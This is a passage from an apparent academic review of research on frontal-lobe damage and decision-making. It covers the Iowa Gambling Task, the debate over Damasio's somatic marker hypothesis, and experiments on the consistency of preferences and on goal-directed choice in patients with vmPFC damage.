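The model's two other adjustable numbers are the weight of gains relative to losses and how consistently the player follows the expectations. Hochman and colleagues estimated all three numbers for each patient and compared them with scans of the damage. Recency was stronger in patients whose damage reached the rear of the vmPFC, and it rose with lesion size. They found no such pattern for the weight of gains relative to losses. On this evidence, the patients cared about losing money but combined their results badly over time.

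That conclusion needs some caution. The study had no healthy comparison group, and its patients came from the same Iowa registry as those in earlier studies, so it is partly a new analysis of old games. The model predicted their choices only modestly better than a baseline that used only how often each patient picked each deck. A different model may also be closer to the truth. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) describes research in which a simple rule, staying with a deck after a win and leaving it after a loss, fitted players' choices better than the kind of model Hochman and colleagues used. A player following that rule would seem to have extreme recency without holding any long-run expectation about the decks.

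Someone who gives too much weight to recent cards should change their mind too often, while someone with poor reversal learning changes it too little. The total IGT score can't distinguish these problems when both lead to drawing from deck B, which can happen because, at almost any point, most of that deck's recent cards have been wins.

### Healthy players and deck B

The Iowa group's interpretation depends on healthy people learning to avoid both bad decks. In 2007, Ching-Hung Lin, Yao-Chu Chiu and their colleagues reported that many healthy players never learn to avoid deck B. They proposed that players care more about how often they lose than about how much they end up with. Deck B has one penalty in every ten cards, the same as the good deck D.

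Healthy players' preference for deck C over deck A is consistent with avoiding frequent net losses. Deck C carries five penalties in its first ten cards, but each penalty is $50 and the card also pays $50, so the player breaks even. Over all 40 cards, only about one in eight leaves the player worse off, compared with half the cards in deck A.

Chiu and Lin tested this idea on 48 college students. They changed the amounts so that five cards in ten from deck C brought a net loss, as in deck A, and kept each deck's total over ten cards the same. If the students cared about the long run, they should still have preferred C to A. They chose the two about equally often and preferred B and D to both. Whether a deck made or lost money overall had no detectable effect on their choices. They did no better over another 100 cards under the same rules.

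Larger losses don't seem to put people off either. Lee, Su and colleagues (2014), in *Are Normal Decision-Makers Sensitive to Changes in Value Contrast under Uncertainty?*, gave 104 students one of two computer versions of the game. In the usual version, the payments and penalties grow slowly as the player works through a deck. In the other, they grew ten times as fast, so deck B's second penalty was $3,750 and a later one was $13,750. Students chose deck B most often in both versions, taking an average of 32 of their 100 cards from it in the usual version and 35 in the steeper one, compared with 27 and 26 from deck D.

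Researchers usually score the game as the number of cards drawn from good decks minus the number drawn from bad decks. Random choice averages zero. The students averaged about 5 in the usual version and about −1 in the steeper version. They were healthy young people, presumably with normal emotions.

The players may not have been trying very hard, since they took part for course credit and the money was not real. But the pattern is common among healthy players. Latibeaudiere and colleagues report that in a 2013 review of published results by Helen Steingroever and her colleagues, healthy players chose deck B as much as deck D in 13 of 17 studies.

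Bechara and colleagues' patients still played worse than healthy people who faced the same decks in the same laboratory, but the preference for deck B makes a low score much harder to interpret. A player who divides the game evenly between B and D because losses there are rare scores zero, and so does a player who has learned nothing and picks at random. In *Twenty Years After the Iowa Gambling Task*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2018) see a deeper problem for the somatic marker hypothesis, Damasio's account of bodily signals. The hypothesis implies that people with intact markers should come to favour the decks that pay in the long run. If many of them don't, then either the markers track something else, such as how often a deck brings a loss, or they don't influence choices very strongly.

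### A game that the patients win

Damage to emotional circuits can help people in some gambles, so it doesn't simply make them worse at choosing. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, a 2005 study by Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues including Bechara and Damasio, describes one such game.

Each player started with $20 in play money and would get a gift certificate for whatever was left at the end. In each of 20 rounds, the player could keep a dollar or invest it on a coin toss. An investor lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails. An invested dollar returned $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to invest every time. A player who did so had only about a 13% chance of ending up with less than $20.

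Shiv and colleagues studied 15 patients with damage to brain areas that matter for emotion, and compared them with 19 healthy people and seven patients with dorsolateral damage. Eight of the 15 had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, which overlaps with the vmPFC. The rest had damage to the amygdala, which is important for fear, or to areas on the right side of the brain that register the state of the body. All 15 had done badly at the IGT.

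| | Emotion-area patients | Healthy people | Dorsolateral patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups invested in most of the early rounds. The healthy people and the patients with dorsolateral damage then became more cautious, especially after a loss, although the odds had not changed. The patients with damage to emotion areas kept investing regardless of the previous result.

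The final amounts exaggerate the advantage of the patients with emotion-area damage. Each investment added 25 cents on average, so at these investment rates the three groups could expect to finish with about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00. The patients with emotion-area damage were lucky with the coin tosses, and the dorsolateral patients were unlucky. The share of rounds invested is better evidence, and it shows a large difference.

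Reluctance to continue after a loss, whatever its cause, costs money in the investment game but helps in the IGT, where a large loss is the main clue that a deck is bad. The patients may have lost this general wariness. This fits the case of the patient on the icy road, which Shiv and colleagues mention as an inspiration. It fits less well with the idea that competent choice always needs an emotional signal, because in the investment game people with less of that signal came closer to the best policy.

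But this result doesn't show that these patients reasoned better than anyone else, because someone who ignored results altogether and invested by habit would also have done well. Shiv and colleagues point out that the players knew the odds of the coin toss, whereas IGT players have to discover the odds by playing. That may also be why the patients showed no recency effect here. Hochman and colleagues' model describes how people learn what a deck is worth, and players in the coin-toss task had no such value to learn.

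### What a low score can and cannot show

The IGT is still widely used. By 2017, Chiu and colleagues had found more than 800 related articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. According to Latibeaudiere and colleagues, people with schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder, gambling problems or drug problems also have trouble with the task. They add that results are often inconsistent, even among healthy players. Some studies they cite link performance to working memory and attention, while others find no link. They call for a clearer account of the mechanisms behind people's choices.

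Rats and mice can learn versions of the game too. *Maximising translational value of the Iowa gambling task in preclinical studies* (Pratt and Morris, 2025) describes some in which the animals work for sweet food and the penalty is a bitter pellet or a period without reward. Rodents need many more training sessions than people do, but most come to prefer the best options. So the core of the task is probably learning from rewards and penalties, which doesn't require verbal reasoning.

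This matters for the claim that the patients' reasoning is intact and that they have lost only their ability to value things. A low score means that a player did not settle on the decks that pay in the long run. The player may never have learned which decks those were, or may have known without finding them any more attractive. Both seem to happen. The results with the reordered decks suggest a failure of learning. But Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which half of the vmPFC patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose badly, so a failure to learn can't fully explain every patient's losses.

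Whichever explanation is right, the evidence concerns internal evaluation, meaning how players estimate how good each deck is, revise that estimate and use it. The task provides almost no evidence about standing goals, because the experimenter supplies the goal and starts the game. It also provides no direct evidence about felt emotion, since we can't tell what players feel from the cards they choose. If the patients' fault is in learning from feedback, many people would count that as a fault in reasoning, in which case these patients are no longer examples of good reasoners who lack only values.

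Card choices alone can't show whether a patient never learned to estimate the decks' value or learned to but isn't influenced by the estimate, because both lead to the same choices. To tell them apart, researchers must either measure what happens in the player's body before each choice or use a task in which patients choose among things whose value to them they already know.

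## Do bodily signals guide choice?

Damasio thinks that emotion helps people choose through the body. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, people learn to associate kinds of situation with the bodily states that followed them, and those states later return and help them pick an option. He thinks patients with vmPFC damage cannot reproduce these states. If he is right, researchers should be able to detect a bodily difference between these patients and players without the damage just before each choice in the IGT.

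### How a marker is supposed to work

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes the mechanism. Suppose a man lends money to a charming acquaintance and loses it, and the loss makes his heart race and his stomach tighten. His ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) then stores a link between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state. The link is only a means of triggering the state again, not a record of the state itself.

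Years later, another charming acquaintance proposes a business deal. As the man recalls relevant facts, the stored link triggers something like the old bodily state, through the amygdala and other structures. Brain areas that register the body's condition respond to the change, and because he is thinking about the deal at the time, this marks the deal as bad. The state works as an alarm if he notices it and may still bias his thinking if he doesn't, perhaps through the chemical messenger dopamine. Either way, he can drop the deal quickly and reason only about the few options that remain.

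Without markers, Damasio writes, the options become "virtually equalized". The person then has to reason through a great many combinations of options and outcomes, which is slow and error-prone. Damasio adds that random and impulsive choice is a related pattern. The hypothesis would then fit both Elliot's long search for a restaurant and his rash investments, but it is hard to test unless it specifies when to expect each kind of behavior.

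The mechanism can also work without the body. In what Damasio calls the "body loop", the heart races and the brain registers it. In the "as-if body loop", the vmPFC acts directly on the brain areas that register the body, and they take on the pattern they would have shown if the heart had raced. Damasio believes that the body loop evolved first, and that people may now use it less often than the as-if loop.

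The as-if loop makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. If someone receives no signals from the body and still chooses well, a defender can credit the as-if loop. Dunn and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to find a test case in which both the as-if loop and every route from body to brain are out of action. Bechara made the idea more testable in 2004 by suggesting that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when outcomes are predictable. Nobody had explained why people would switch loops this way, but if they do, people without bodily feedback should do badly at the IGT, because players cannot predict the next penalty.

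### Sweating before a bad choice

Emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly, and sweaty skin conducts electricity better. Electrodes on the fingers can detect this change, which psychologists call a skin conductance response. In 1996 Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues recorded these responses in 12 healthy people and seven patients with vmPFC damage while they played the IGT. The researchers left long gaps between cards, typically more than 15 seconds, so that skin conductance could settle. They were most interested in the responses during the five seconds before a player chose.

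Both groups sweated after wins and losses, so the patients did react to the results of their choices. After playing for a while, the healthy players also began to sweat before choosing, and they sweated more before taking a card from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response, and they kept choosing the bad decks.

A year later the same group published *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), a study of ten healthy people and six patients. This time the experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it.

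*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, by Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, later summarised the usual order of events in healthy players. From about card 10, the players had met some penalties but had no idea what was going on. During this stretch they began to sweat more before choosing from bad decks and to prefer the good ones. At about card 50 they had a hunch about which decks were risky. By about card 80 most could explain which decks were bad and why. Three of the ten never could, but they still sweated before choosing from the bad decks and chose well.

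Three of the six patients worked out the game and could describe which decks lost money in the long run, but they kept choosing those decks and showed no anticipatory sweating. For the study of practical reasoning, this is the most important finding in the Iowa experiments because it shows a clear gap between knowing what to do and doing it, although it comes from only three people. Elliot's remark that he still wouldn't know what to do followed tests about imaginary situations, whereas these patients understood the game they were actually playing and only had to choose different decks to win.

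### Asking sharper questions

The claim in the paper's title is about the healthy players, and it depends on how well the experimenters measured what those players knew. Maia and McClelland (2004) argued in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* that the Iowa questions were too vague. Someone asked to say everything they know about a game may leave out an idea they are still unsure of, or forget to mention it.

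Forty undergraduates played the game. Half answered the original Iowa questions, and the other half answered a structured questionnaire at the same points. These players rated each deck and explained the rating. They estimated its average net result, then estimated separately how much it paid, how often it brought a loss and how large the losses were. They also named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one for the rest of the game. From the separate estimates, Maia and McClelland calculated the result per card that the player ought to expect:

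$$\text{expected net} = w - \frac{n}{10}\,\ell$$

Here $w$ is the pay per card, $n$ is the number of losing cards in ten and $\ell$ is the average size of a loss. If a player said that deck B pays $100 per card and takes away $1,250 once in ten cards, the expected net calculated from that answer would be $100 − $125 = −$25 per card, which is correct.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. The Iowa group counted only decks C and D as good, but A and B look better early on, and players can judge only from their own experience. So the two researchers counted an answer or a choice as correct if it picked one of the two decks with the best average result for that player so far.

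By this standard, after 20 cards, at the first interruption, most players already knew which decks were better. This was true on every measure and at every later interruption. Their answers were right more often than their choices were. When players chose well, they could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. One of the few exceptions had apparently started picking at random. Another gave figures that pointed to the wrong decks, but her verbal explanation was good enough to guide her choices.

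Like the Iowa players, the students who answered the original questions chose well while they seemed to have only a hunch. They took about 59 of their 100 cards from decks C and D, compared with about 64 in the questionnaire group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two groups therefore probably knew similar amounts, and answers to the vague original questions didn't show everything the students knew. The questionnaire may have helped a little, because players were especially likely to choose a good deck on the first card after answering it.

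This undermines the evidence for unconscious guidance, but it doesn't prove that conscious knowledge guided the choices. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that people may be able to report knowledge that played no part in their choice. Their study did not measure sweating or include any patients. Maia and McClelland also point out that the early preference for good decks in the 1997 study, before players had a hunch, was not statistically significant.

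### The argument over the gap

In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues wrote that the hypothesis concerns emotional signals, whether conscious or not, so players' knowledge of the game doesn't undermine it. Dunn and colleagues saw this as a retreat from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals. Their criticism is only partly fair, since Damasio had allowed for conscious markers in 1996. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a review sympathetic to Damasio, also objects that critics seem to assume markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning. But the 1997 paper was famous for its claim about unconscious signals, and that claim had lost most of its support.

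The Iowa group then used Maia and McClelland's main result to support their own hypothesis. Healthy players had stated the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. According to Bechara and colleagues, the hypothesis addresses this gap between knowledge and action, because it holds that an emotional signal helps people act on what they know. They also asked why, if sweating is merely a consequence of knowing that a deck is bad, the patients who knew this did not sweat.

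In a 2005 reply, Maia and McClelland offered a simpler reason for the gap in healthy players. A player who is unsure what the decks are worth should sometimes try one that looks worse, to learn more about it. So a player can name deck D as the best and still sensibly take the next card from C. Exploration is a poor explanation for the three patients' choices, though, because they already knew why the bad decks were bad.

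Maia and McClelland attributed the patients' behavior to a problem with reversal learning. They cited a 1994 experiment by Edmund Rolls and his colleagues, in which people with damage to the lower frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the experimenters swapped the rules, the patients could report the change but did not adapt to it. The experiment shows a gap between knowing and doing in a very simple task, but calling it a reversal problem does not explain it. Maia and McClelland admitted in 2004 that nobody had fully explained why patients can report such a change and carry on as before.

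Their most promising suggestion is that the lesion breaks the direct connection from the vmPFC to the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia that helps select actions. The vmPFC has separate outputs to centres that control sweating and heart rate, and a large lesion could disable both sets. The patient would then know which deck was bad but fail to avoid it and fail to sweat, even if sweating had never influenced anyone's choices. That answers the Iowa group's question. It also has some independent support, because damage to the parts of the striatum that receive the vmPFC's outputs impairs reversal learning as well.

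The Iowa group also argued that knowledge could not be why healthy players sweat before choosing a bad deck, because the sweating begins too early in the game. Maia and McClelland reanalyzed their own data using the Iowa definition of a good deck, and found that on every measure, at least 80% of their players knew by card 50 that decks C and D were better. In the 1997 study, Maia and McClelland found no statistically significant evidence that players sweated more before choosing bad decks any earlier than card 50. They concluded that none of the evidence required the hypothesis, but did not claim to have disproved it.

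### Recording knowledge and sweat together

Neither side had asked the same players precise questions and also measured their skin responses. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) did both with 32 people, mostly postgraduates at the University of Nottingham. Half answered the Iowa questions and half answered the questionnaire. They played for real money and heard a recording of a man shouting "Yippee!" after each win or "Doh!" after each loss.

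Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before that point, Fernie and Tunney found no difference in how much players sweated before choosing from good and bad decks. With so few players, they could have missed a small difference, but the original evidence was no stronger. They note that the corresponding difference in the 1997 study never reached statistical significance.

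They did find a different early response. Before players could say which decks were better, they sweated more after penalties from the bad decks than after penalties from the good ones, but only if they later figured out the game. A strong bodily reaction to a loss might help people learn from it, or people who pay closer attention may both react more and learn more.

Other experiments have mixed results. Fernie and Tunney describe a 2006 study by Gutbrod and colleagues in which healthy players chose well long before their anticipatory sweating differed between decks. A 2009 study by Guillaume and colleagues is more favourable to Damasio. Players did better if they knew more and also if they sweated more before bad decks than before good ones, and these two measures were unrelated. This suggests that the bodily response may contribute something that knowledge does not. But Guillaume and colleagues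 questioned players only at the end, so they could not tell whether the knowledge or the bodily response came first.

Dunn and colleagues describe a larger study by Crone and colleagues, who gave 96 students a modified version of the game and divided them into thirds by score. Only the best third sweated more before choosing from the bad decks. The middle third also learned to play well, but their sweating and heart rate showed no such difference. They seem to have managed without a bodily signal, though they could have relied on one that nobody measured.

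Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, questioned whether either side had much good play to explain. They obtained the original records and counted the cards taken from each deck:

| Average cards out of 100 | Deck A (bad) | Deck B (bad) | Deck C (good) | Deck D (good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa questions | 14.4 | 27.0 | 30.7 | 28.0 |
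| Detailed questionnaire | 14.5 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 32.6 |

Players avoided deck A but not deck B. Chiu and colleagues conclude that frequent gains attracted players to deck B, and that the data support neither unconscious emotion nor explicit knowledge as a source of farsighted play. Both groups took most of their cards from the good decks, and some early choices of deck B count as good under Maia and McClelland's definition, so Chiu and colleagues go too far when they also call the players shortsighted.

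### What the sweat may mean

Even a reliable anticipatory response might track how much is at stake rather than warn about bad decks. In the original game, the bad decks also have larger wins and losses. Tomb and colleagues (2002) made a version in which the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing them.

Damasio and his colleagues replied that markers can be positive as well as negative, so players might sweat at the prospect of a good deck. That is possible, but if sweating can mean either "good" or "bad", the brain needs some further signal to distinguish them, and Maia and McClelland point out that the Iowa group had not found one. Dunn and colleagues add that skin conductance is generally poor at separating pleasant from unpleasant states.

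The response may also come after the decision. In a similar task with rhesus monkeys, Amiez and colleagues (2003) found that skin responses were associated with waiting for a reward after the animal had decided. Skin conductance changes slowly, so in people it is hard to tell whether a response reflects choosing a card or waiting for its result. Dunn and colleagues also point out that the strongest responses come just before players take a card from a bad deck, so if these responses are warnings, they have failed to prevent the bad choice.

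### Players with less feedback from the body

A better test is to reduce the signals from the body and see whether people choose worse. Heims and colleagues (2004) tested six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating, which stops the body from producing its normal automatic responses. If bodily signals guide choice, these patients should have done badly at the Iowa Gambling Task (IGT), but according to Dunn and colleagues they did significantly better than healthy people.

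The as-if loop is a less convincing defence here than usual, because brain scans of 15 people with the disease showed less grey matter in the insula and anterior cingulate, areas that help represent the state of the body. Their as-if loops may not have been intact either. Heims and colleagues noted that the patients still received other feedback, for instance from their muscles. The disease also begins in middle age, after people have had decades to learn emotional associations, though they could not have learned before falling ill what these four decks would pay.

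North and O'Carroll (2001) tested people with spinal cord injuries at the sixth neck vertebra, which block much of the feeling from the body below. The patients played as well as healthy people. North and O'Carroll suggested that hormones and the nerves of the face might matter more than signals through the spinal cord. Dunn and colleagues add that people injured years ago may have come to rely on the as-if loop, so testing them soon after the injury might give a different result.

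A few findings support the idea that bodily signals guide choice. The Iowa group reported that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces the signals that nerves carry to the brain, were mildly impaired at the Iowa Gambling Task, but as of 2006 this work had appeared only in conference abstracts. Martin and colleagues (2004) studied people with epilepsy who had implants that stimulate the vagus nerve, a major route from the body to the brain. Their choices improved during the game with the stimulation on and got worse with it off, but their overall scores did not differ. In *Higher Autonomic Activation Predicts Better Performance in Iowa Gambling Task*, Drucaroff, Kievit and colleagues found that among 18 healthy people, those with more autonomic activity at rest played better. This is a correlation, and fitness or alertness might explain it.

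Together, these studies make it unlikely that people need feedback from the body to choose well in this game. They are direct evidence against Bechara's suggestion that uncertain choices depend on the body loop. The body may still be one influence among several. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* is more critical, describing Damasio's hypothesis as a weakened revival of the James–Lange theory, the nineteenth-century idea that emotional feelings come from sensing changes in one's own body.

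### Emotion or evaluation

Good choices could require emotion even if they do not require bodily signals. Damasio, however, does not claim that they require felt emotion. He wrote in 1996 that many daily decisions undoubtedly proceed without feelings, because the marker can work without attention. The skin measurements could not have shown whether good choices require feelings, since a person can sweat without feeling anything in particular.

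The evidence is mixed if "emotion" also includes reactions that people don't feel. Dunn and colleagues describe a patient, RMB, who had frontal damage and did badly at the IGT but whose reported and bodily reactions to emotional pictures were normal. They take this to suggest that emotional signals are neither necessary nor sufficient for the task. The case can show only that such reactions are not sufficient, and reacting to a picture differs from anticipating a loss. The students in Crone's middle group are better evidence that people can manage without an emotional signal, but only if the sensors missed nothing important.

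The dispute barely challenges the claim that choice needs some internal evaluation, because both sides assume it. The players in Maia and McClelland's study could estimate what each deck was worth. The route Maia and McClelland propose from the vmPFC to the striatum would also carry information about value, but without involving the skin or heart. Once the body and conscious feeling are removed, the as-if loop is hard to distinguish from an internal evaluation, because it is a brain state that marks an option as good or bad and makes the person more or less likely to choose it. A machine could have something similar without a body. But none of these experiments tested whether choice needs evaluation, since none compared players who evaluated the decks with players who didn't evaluate them at all.

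The three patients who understood the game make it harder to say that such patients lose the ability to evaluate their options. They judged the decks correctly, at least in words, but did not act on that judgement. The brain may keep a separate estimate that guides action, and theirs may have been damaged or never have come to match what they could say. Alternatively, they may have had a good estimate that did not influence their choices.

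## What happens to preferences after frontal damage

Choosing between two chocolate bars doesn't require estimating odds or learning anything. If vmPFC damage destroys a person's ability to judge what things are worth to them, it should impair even choices this simple. Several laboratories have therefore asked patients what they like, usually two items at a time, and checked whether their answers were consistent.

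### Choosing in circles

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be exploited. Suppose A, B and C are concert tickets and she holds C. She pays a dealer a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now has her original ticket and three dollars less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

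In 2007 Fellows and Farah looked for such circles using simple preference questions that involved no risk. People with vmPFC damage chose in circles more often than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) found that patients choosing between real foods also more often broke the rules that anyone maximising a fixed set of values would obey. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows, 2012) suggested that the patients' values fluctuate from one choice to the next.

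Healthy people are inconsistent too, so these results may not mean that the patients no longer have real preferences. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019), 33 healthy people each made 108 choices among lotteries, and no participant was fully consistent. The median participant broke the consistency rule 59 times, compared with about 4,600 times for a simulated player who chose at random.

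Damage outside the frontal lobes can also make choices less consistent. Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, asked people with epilepsy to choose between candy bars. The 31 patients with hippocampal damage made intransitive choices about 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for healthy people and for patients whose epilepsy began elsewhere. All the groups made very few mistakes when picking the larger of two numbers. Enkavi and colleagues think the hippocampus supplies memories people use to judge how much they would enjoy each bar.

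### Why counting circles is not enough

A circle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, can come from circular preferences or from preferences that keep changing. Suppose two people each choose once between each pair of these options. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are circles. Someone who likes all three options equally and picks at random will produce a circle a quarter of the time, while someone with fixed circular preferences will produce one every time. If both produce a circle, their answers could be identical.

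With more items, the count can even make the wrong person look irrational. Ten chocolate bars form 120 different groups of three. Imagine a person with one fixed circle among his three favourites, who ranks everything else consistently. He produces one circle out of 120. The person who picks on a whim produces 30 on average, so she looks thirty times as irrational, although only he has preferences that a dealer can reliably exploit. (She may also pay to swap back and forth, but the dealer would have to wait for her to change her mind.)

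To separate the two, researchers have to ask the same question many times. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, did this using a test that Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues had developed. The test assumes that every choice follows some complete ranking of the items, but allows the ranking to differ from one choice to the next. Whenever the current ranking puts X above Y and Y above Z, it must also put X above Z. So if a person usually chooses X over Y and usually chooses Y over Z, they can't choose X over Z too rarely:

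$$P_{XY} + P_{YZ} - P_{XZ} \leq 1$$

Here $P_{XY}$ is the proportion of times the person chooses X over Y. The man with the fixed circle always chooses A over B and B over C but never A over C, so his total is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and he fails. The woman who picks on a whim gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and passes.

### Thirteen patients and 39 tests

Yu and colleagues tested 13 people with vmPFC damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Participants chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. To make the choices hard, the researchers picked artworks and chocolate bars that people tend to like about equally, and gambles with the same average payoff.

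Five items in each category made ten pairs, and participants saw each pair 15 times, usually over two sessions on different days. Among these trials, they also saw pairs from a larger set of ten or eleven items, each shown only once. Yu and colleagues used this larger set to count inconsistent choices by the older method, which ranks each person's items and counts the choices that go against the ranking.

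| | vmPFC damage | Other frontal damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 10 | 20 |
| Failed tests of transitivity | 0 of 39 | 1 of 30 | 5 of 60 |
| Choices against own ranking | 9.9% | 9.1% | 5.7% |
| Random variation in fitted model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

No patient with vmPFC damage failed in any category. The six failures in the other groups may be false positives, since a test with a 5% error rate can produce about that many in 129 attempts. By the older measure, which counts inconsistent choices, the vmPFC patients performed much like those in earlier studies, so their impairment was not unusually mild. The patients with other frontal damage made nearly as many inconsistent choices, which earlier studies had not found.

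The last row comes from a model of decision-making in which evidence builds up, with random variation, towards one option or the other until it reaches a threshold. Of the model's parameters, only the amount of random variation differed between the groups, and it was highest in people with vmPFC damage. Yu and colleagues conclude that an intact vmPFC keeps preferences steady, but that people can have preferences without it.

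This argument has a gap, because someone who chose by tossing a coin would also pass the test. So we need separate evidence that the patients' preferences guided their choices. Yu and colleagues give detailed results for the four patients with the most inconsistent choices. One of them chose their favourite artwork over each of the two lowest-ranked ones in all 30 trials. Another chose the higher-ranked artwork between 53% and 73% of the time, which is much closer to chance. But even this patient chose the top-ranked gamble over the bottom one 14 times out of 15.

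The patients also decided quickly. When they chose against their own ranking, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for healthy people, and their other choices were at least as quick as everyone else's. They had unlimited time and nearly equal options, much like the man who spent half an hour choosing between two appointment dates. The long indecision in the famous stories is therefore not a general effect of vmPFC damage. It may occur only when a person can keep finding new reasons, which two pictures on a screen don't provide.

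The reason the patients' choices varied is less clear. The damage may have made their estimates of value noisier. Alternatively, healthy people may seem steadier partly because they remember what they chose last time and choose it again. Yu and colleagues consider both explanations. If the second is right, the vmPFC might not contribute to valuation at all.

### Wanting less and pressing as much

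In Yu's experiment, patients only had to look at two items and pick one. In life, people often also have to stop doing something because they no longer want what it brings. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* (Reber, Feinstein and colleagues, 2017) tested this ability in six patients with vmPFC damage, using a method from animal research.

*Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) describes the procedure. Participants learned that one key made a vending machine release a sweet food and another a savoury one. They liked the two about equally. They then pressed the keys to collect as much of each food as they wanted to eat later. Next, the experimenters gave them a bowl of one of the foods and told them to eat as much as they could. Finally, the participants could press the keys again, knowing they would have to eat whatever they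 collected.

After filling up on one food, healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage pressed the key for it less often. Patients with vmPFC damage pressed as often as before, even though they had learned normally what each key produced and, like the others, now rated the food as less desirable.

This is another gap between knowing and doing. In the Iowa Gambling Task, three patients could say which decks were bad but still chose them. The gap is more surprising in Reber's patients because they only needed to know that they were full of crisps, for example, and that a certain key brought more crisps, while the Iowa patients had to understand a tricky game.

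Manohar and Akam point out a weakness in the design. In the animal version, no food arrives during the final test, so the animal has to remember what each action used to bring. In Reber's version, the capsules kept arriving. A healthy person could have pressed the key out of habit, seen another unwanted capsule and then stopped. The patients might have failed only because they have trouble changing any established response, which would fit their well-known difficulty with reversal learning. Manohar and Akam suggest a comparison in which one key stops delivering food.

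Whichever explanation is right, the patients' reported evaluation of the food changed normally but failed to influence which keys they pressed. Yu's patients did choose according to their preferences, though less reliably than other people. Perhaps preferences still guide patients with frontal damage when the item is in front of them, but not when they have to apply a food's new value to the action that produces it. As far as these studies show, nobody has tested the same patients on both tasks.

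### Mostly small effects

Messimeris and colleagues reviewed group studies of vmPFC damage published between 1990 and 2023. Patients with this damage enjoyed winning money about as much as other people, according to both their ratings and their bodily responses. Outside social life, their clearest problem was updating the value of something after circumstances changed. Effects on choice itself were usually small or inconsistent. For example, some studies found that patients were less willing to wait for a larger reward, while others found no difference. Findings on risk were mixed in the same way.

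Frontal damage had more consistent effects on how patients valued other people. Patients were less reluctant to deal with people the experimenters described as socially deviant, and they had trouble revising their opinion of someone after learning how that person behaved. Elliot may have had this narrower problem. It would explain his worst decision, to put his savings into a business with a man his old company had fired, better than a general loss of values would. In other experiments, however, patients trusted strangers less than healthy people did.

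Frontal damage can also reduce some common errors. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) asked people to pick which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on it. Healthy people's bets were influenced by their previous bet and by the option they had rejected, and these biases were weaker in people with medial prefrontal damage. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024) describes a task in which people tend to stick with a chosen goal after switching has become the better choice. Among 23 patients with damage in various parts of the brain, those with vmPFC damage did this less.

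That result bears on standing goals, which the other experiments barely tested. It fits the cases of Phineas Gage, who dropped his plans as soon as he had made them, and Elliot, whose businesses were short-lived. It is harder to reconcile with Reber's patients, who kept working for a food they no longer wanted. But pressing a familiar key may depend on habit, while staying with a goal probably depends more on attention. The task also supplied the goals, so it measured how long people stay committed to a goal, not whether they form their own.

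Most of the patients in these studies had damage on only one side, and the intact side may have compensated, which could explain the small effects. The groups were also small, often ten people or fewer. So the studies may underestimate what a person would lose if both sides were completely destroyed.

### When money no longer makes people try harder

Damage deeper in the brain can have a much larger effect. In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) tested 13 people with auto-activation deficit, the condition in which people do almost nothing without prompting. All had damage to the striatum and pallidum, parts of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain. For comparison, they tested 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease, since that disease also often causes apathy.

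Participants squeezed a handgrip in two tasks. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the people with Parkinson's disease did, so they had the strength. Their skin conductance also responded to the money as it did in the people with Parkinson's. But unlike the people with Parkinson's, they did not adjust their grip to the amount at stake.

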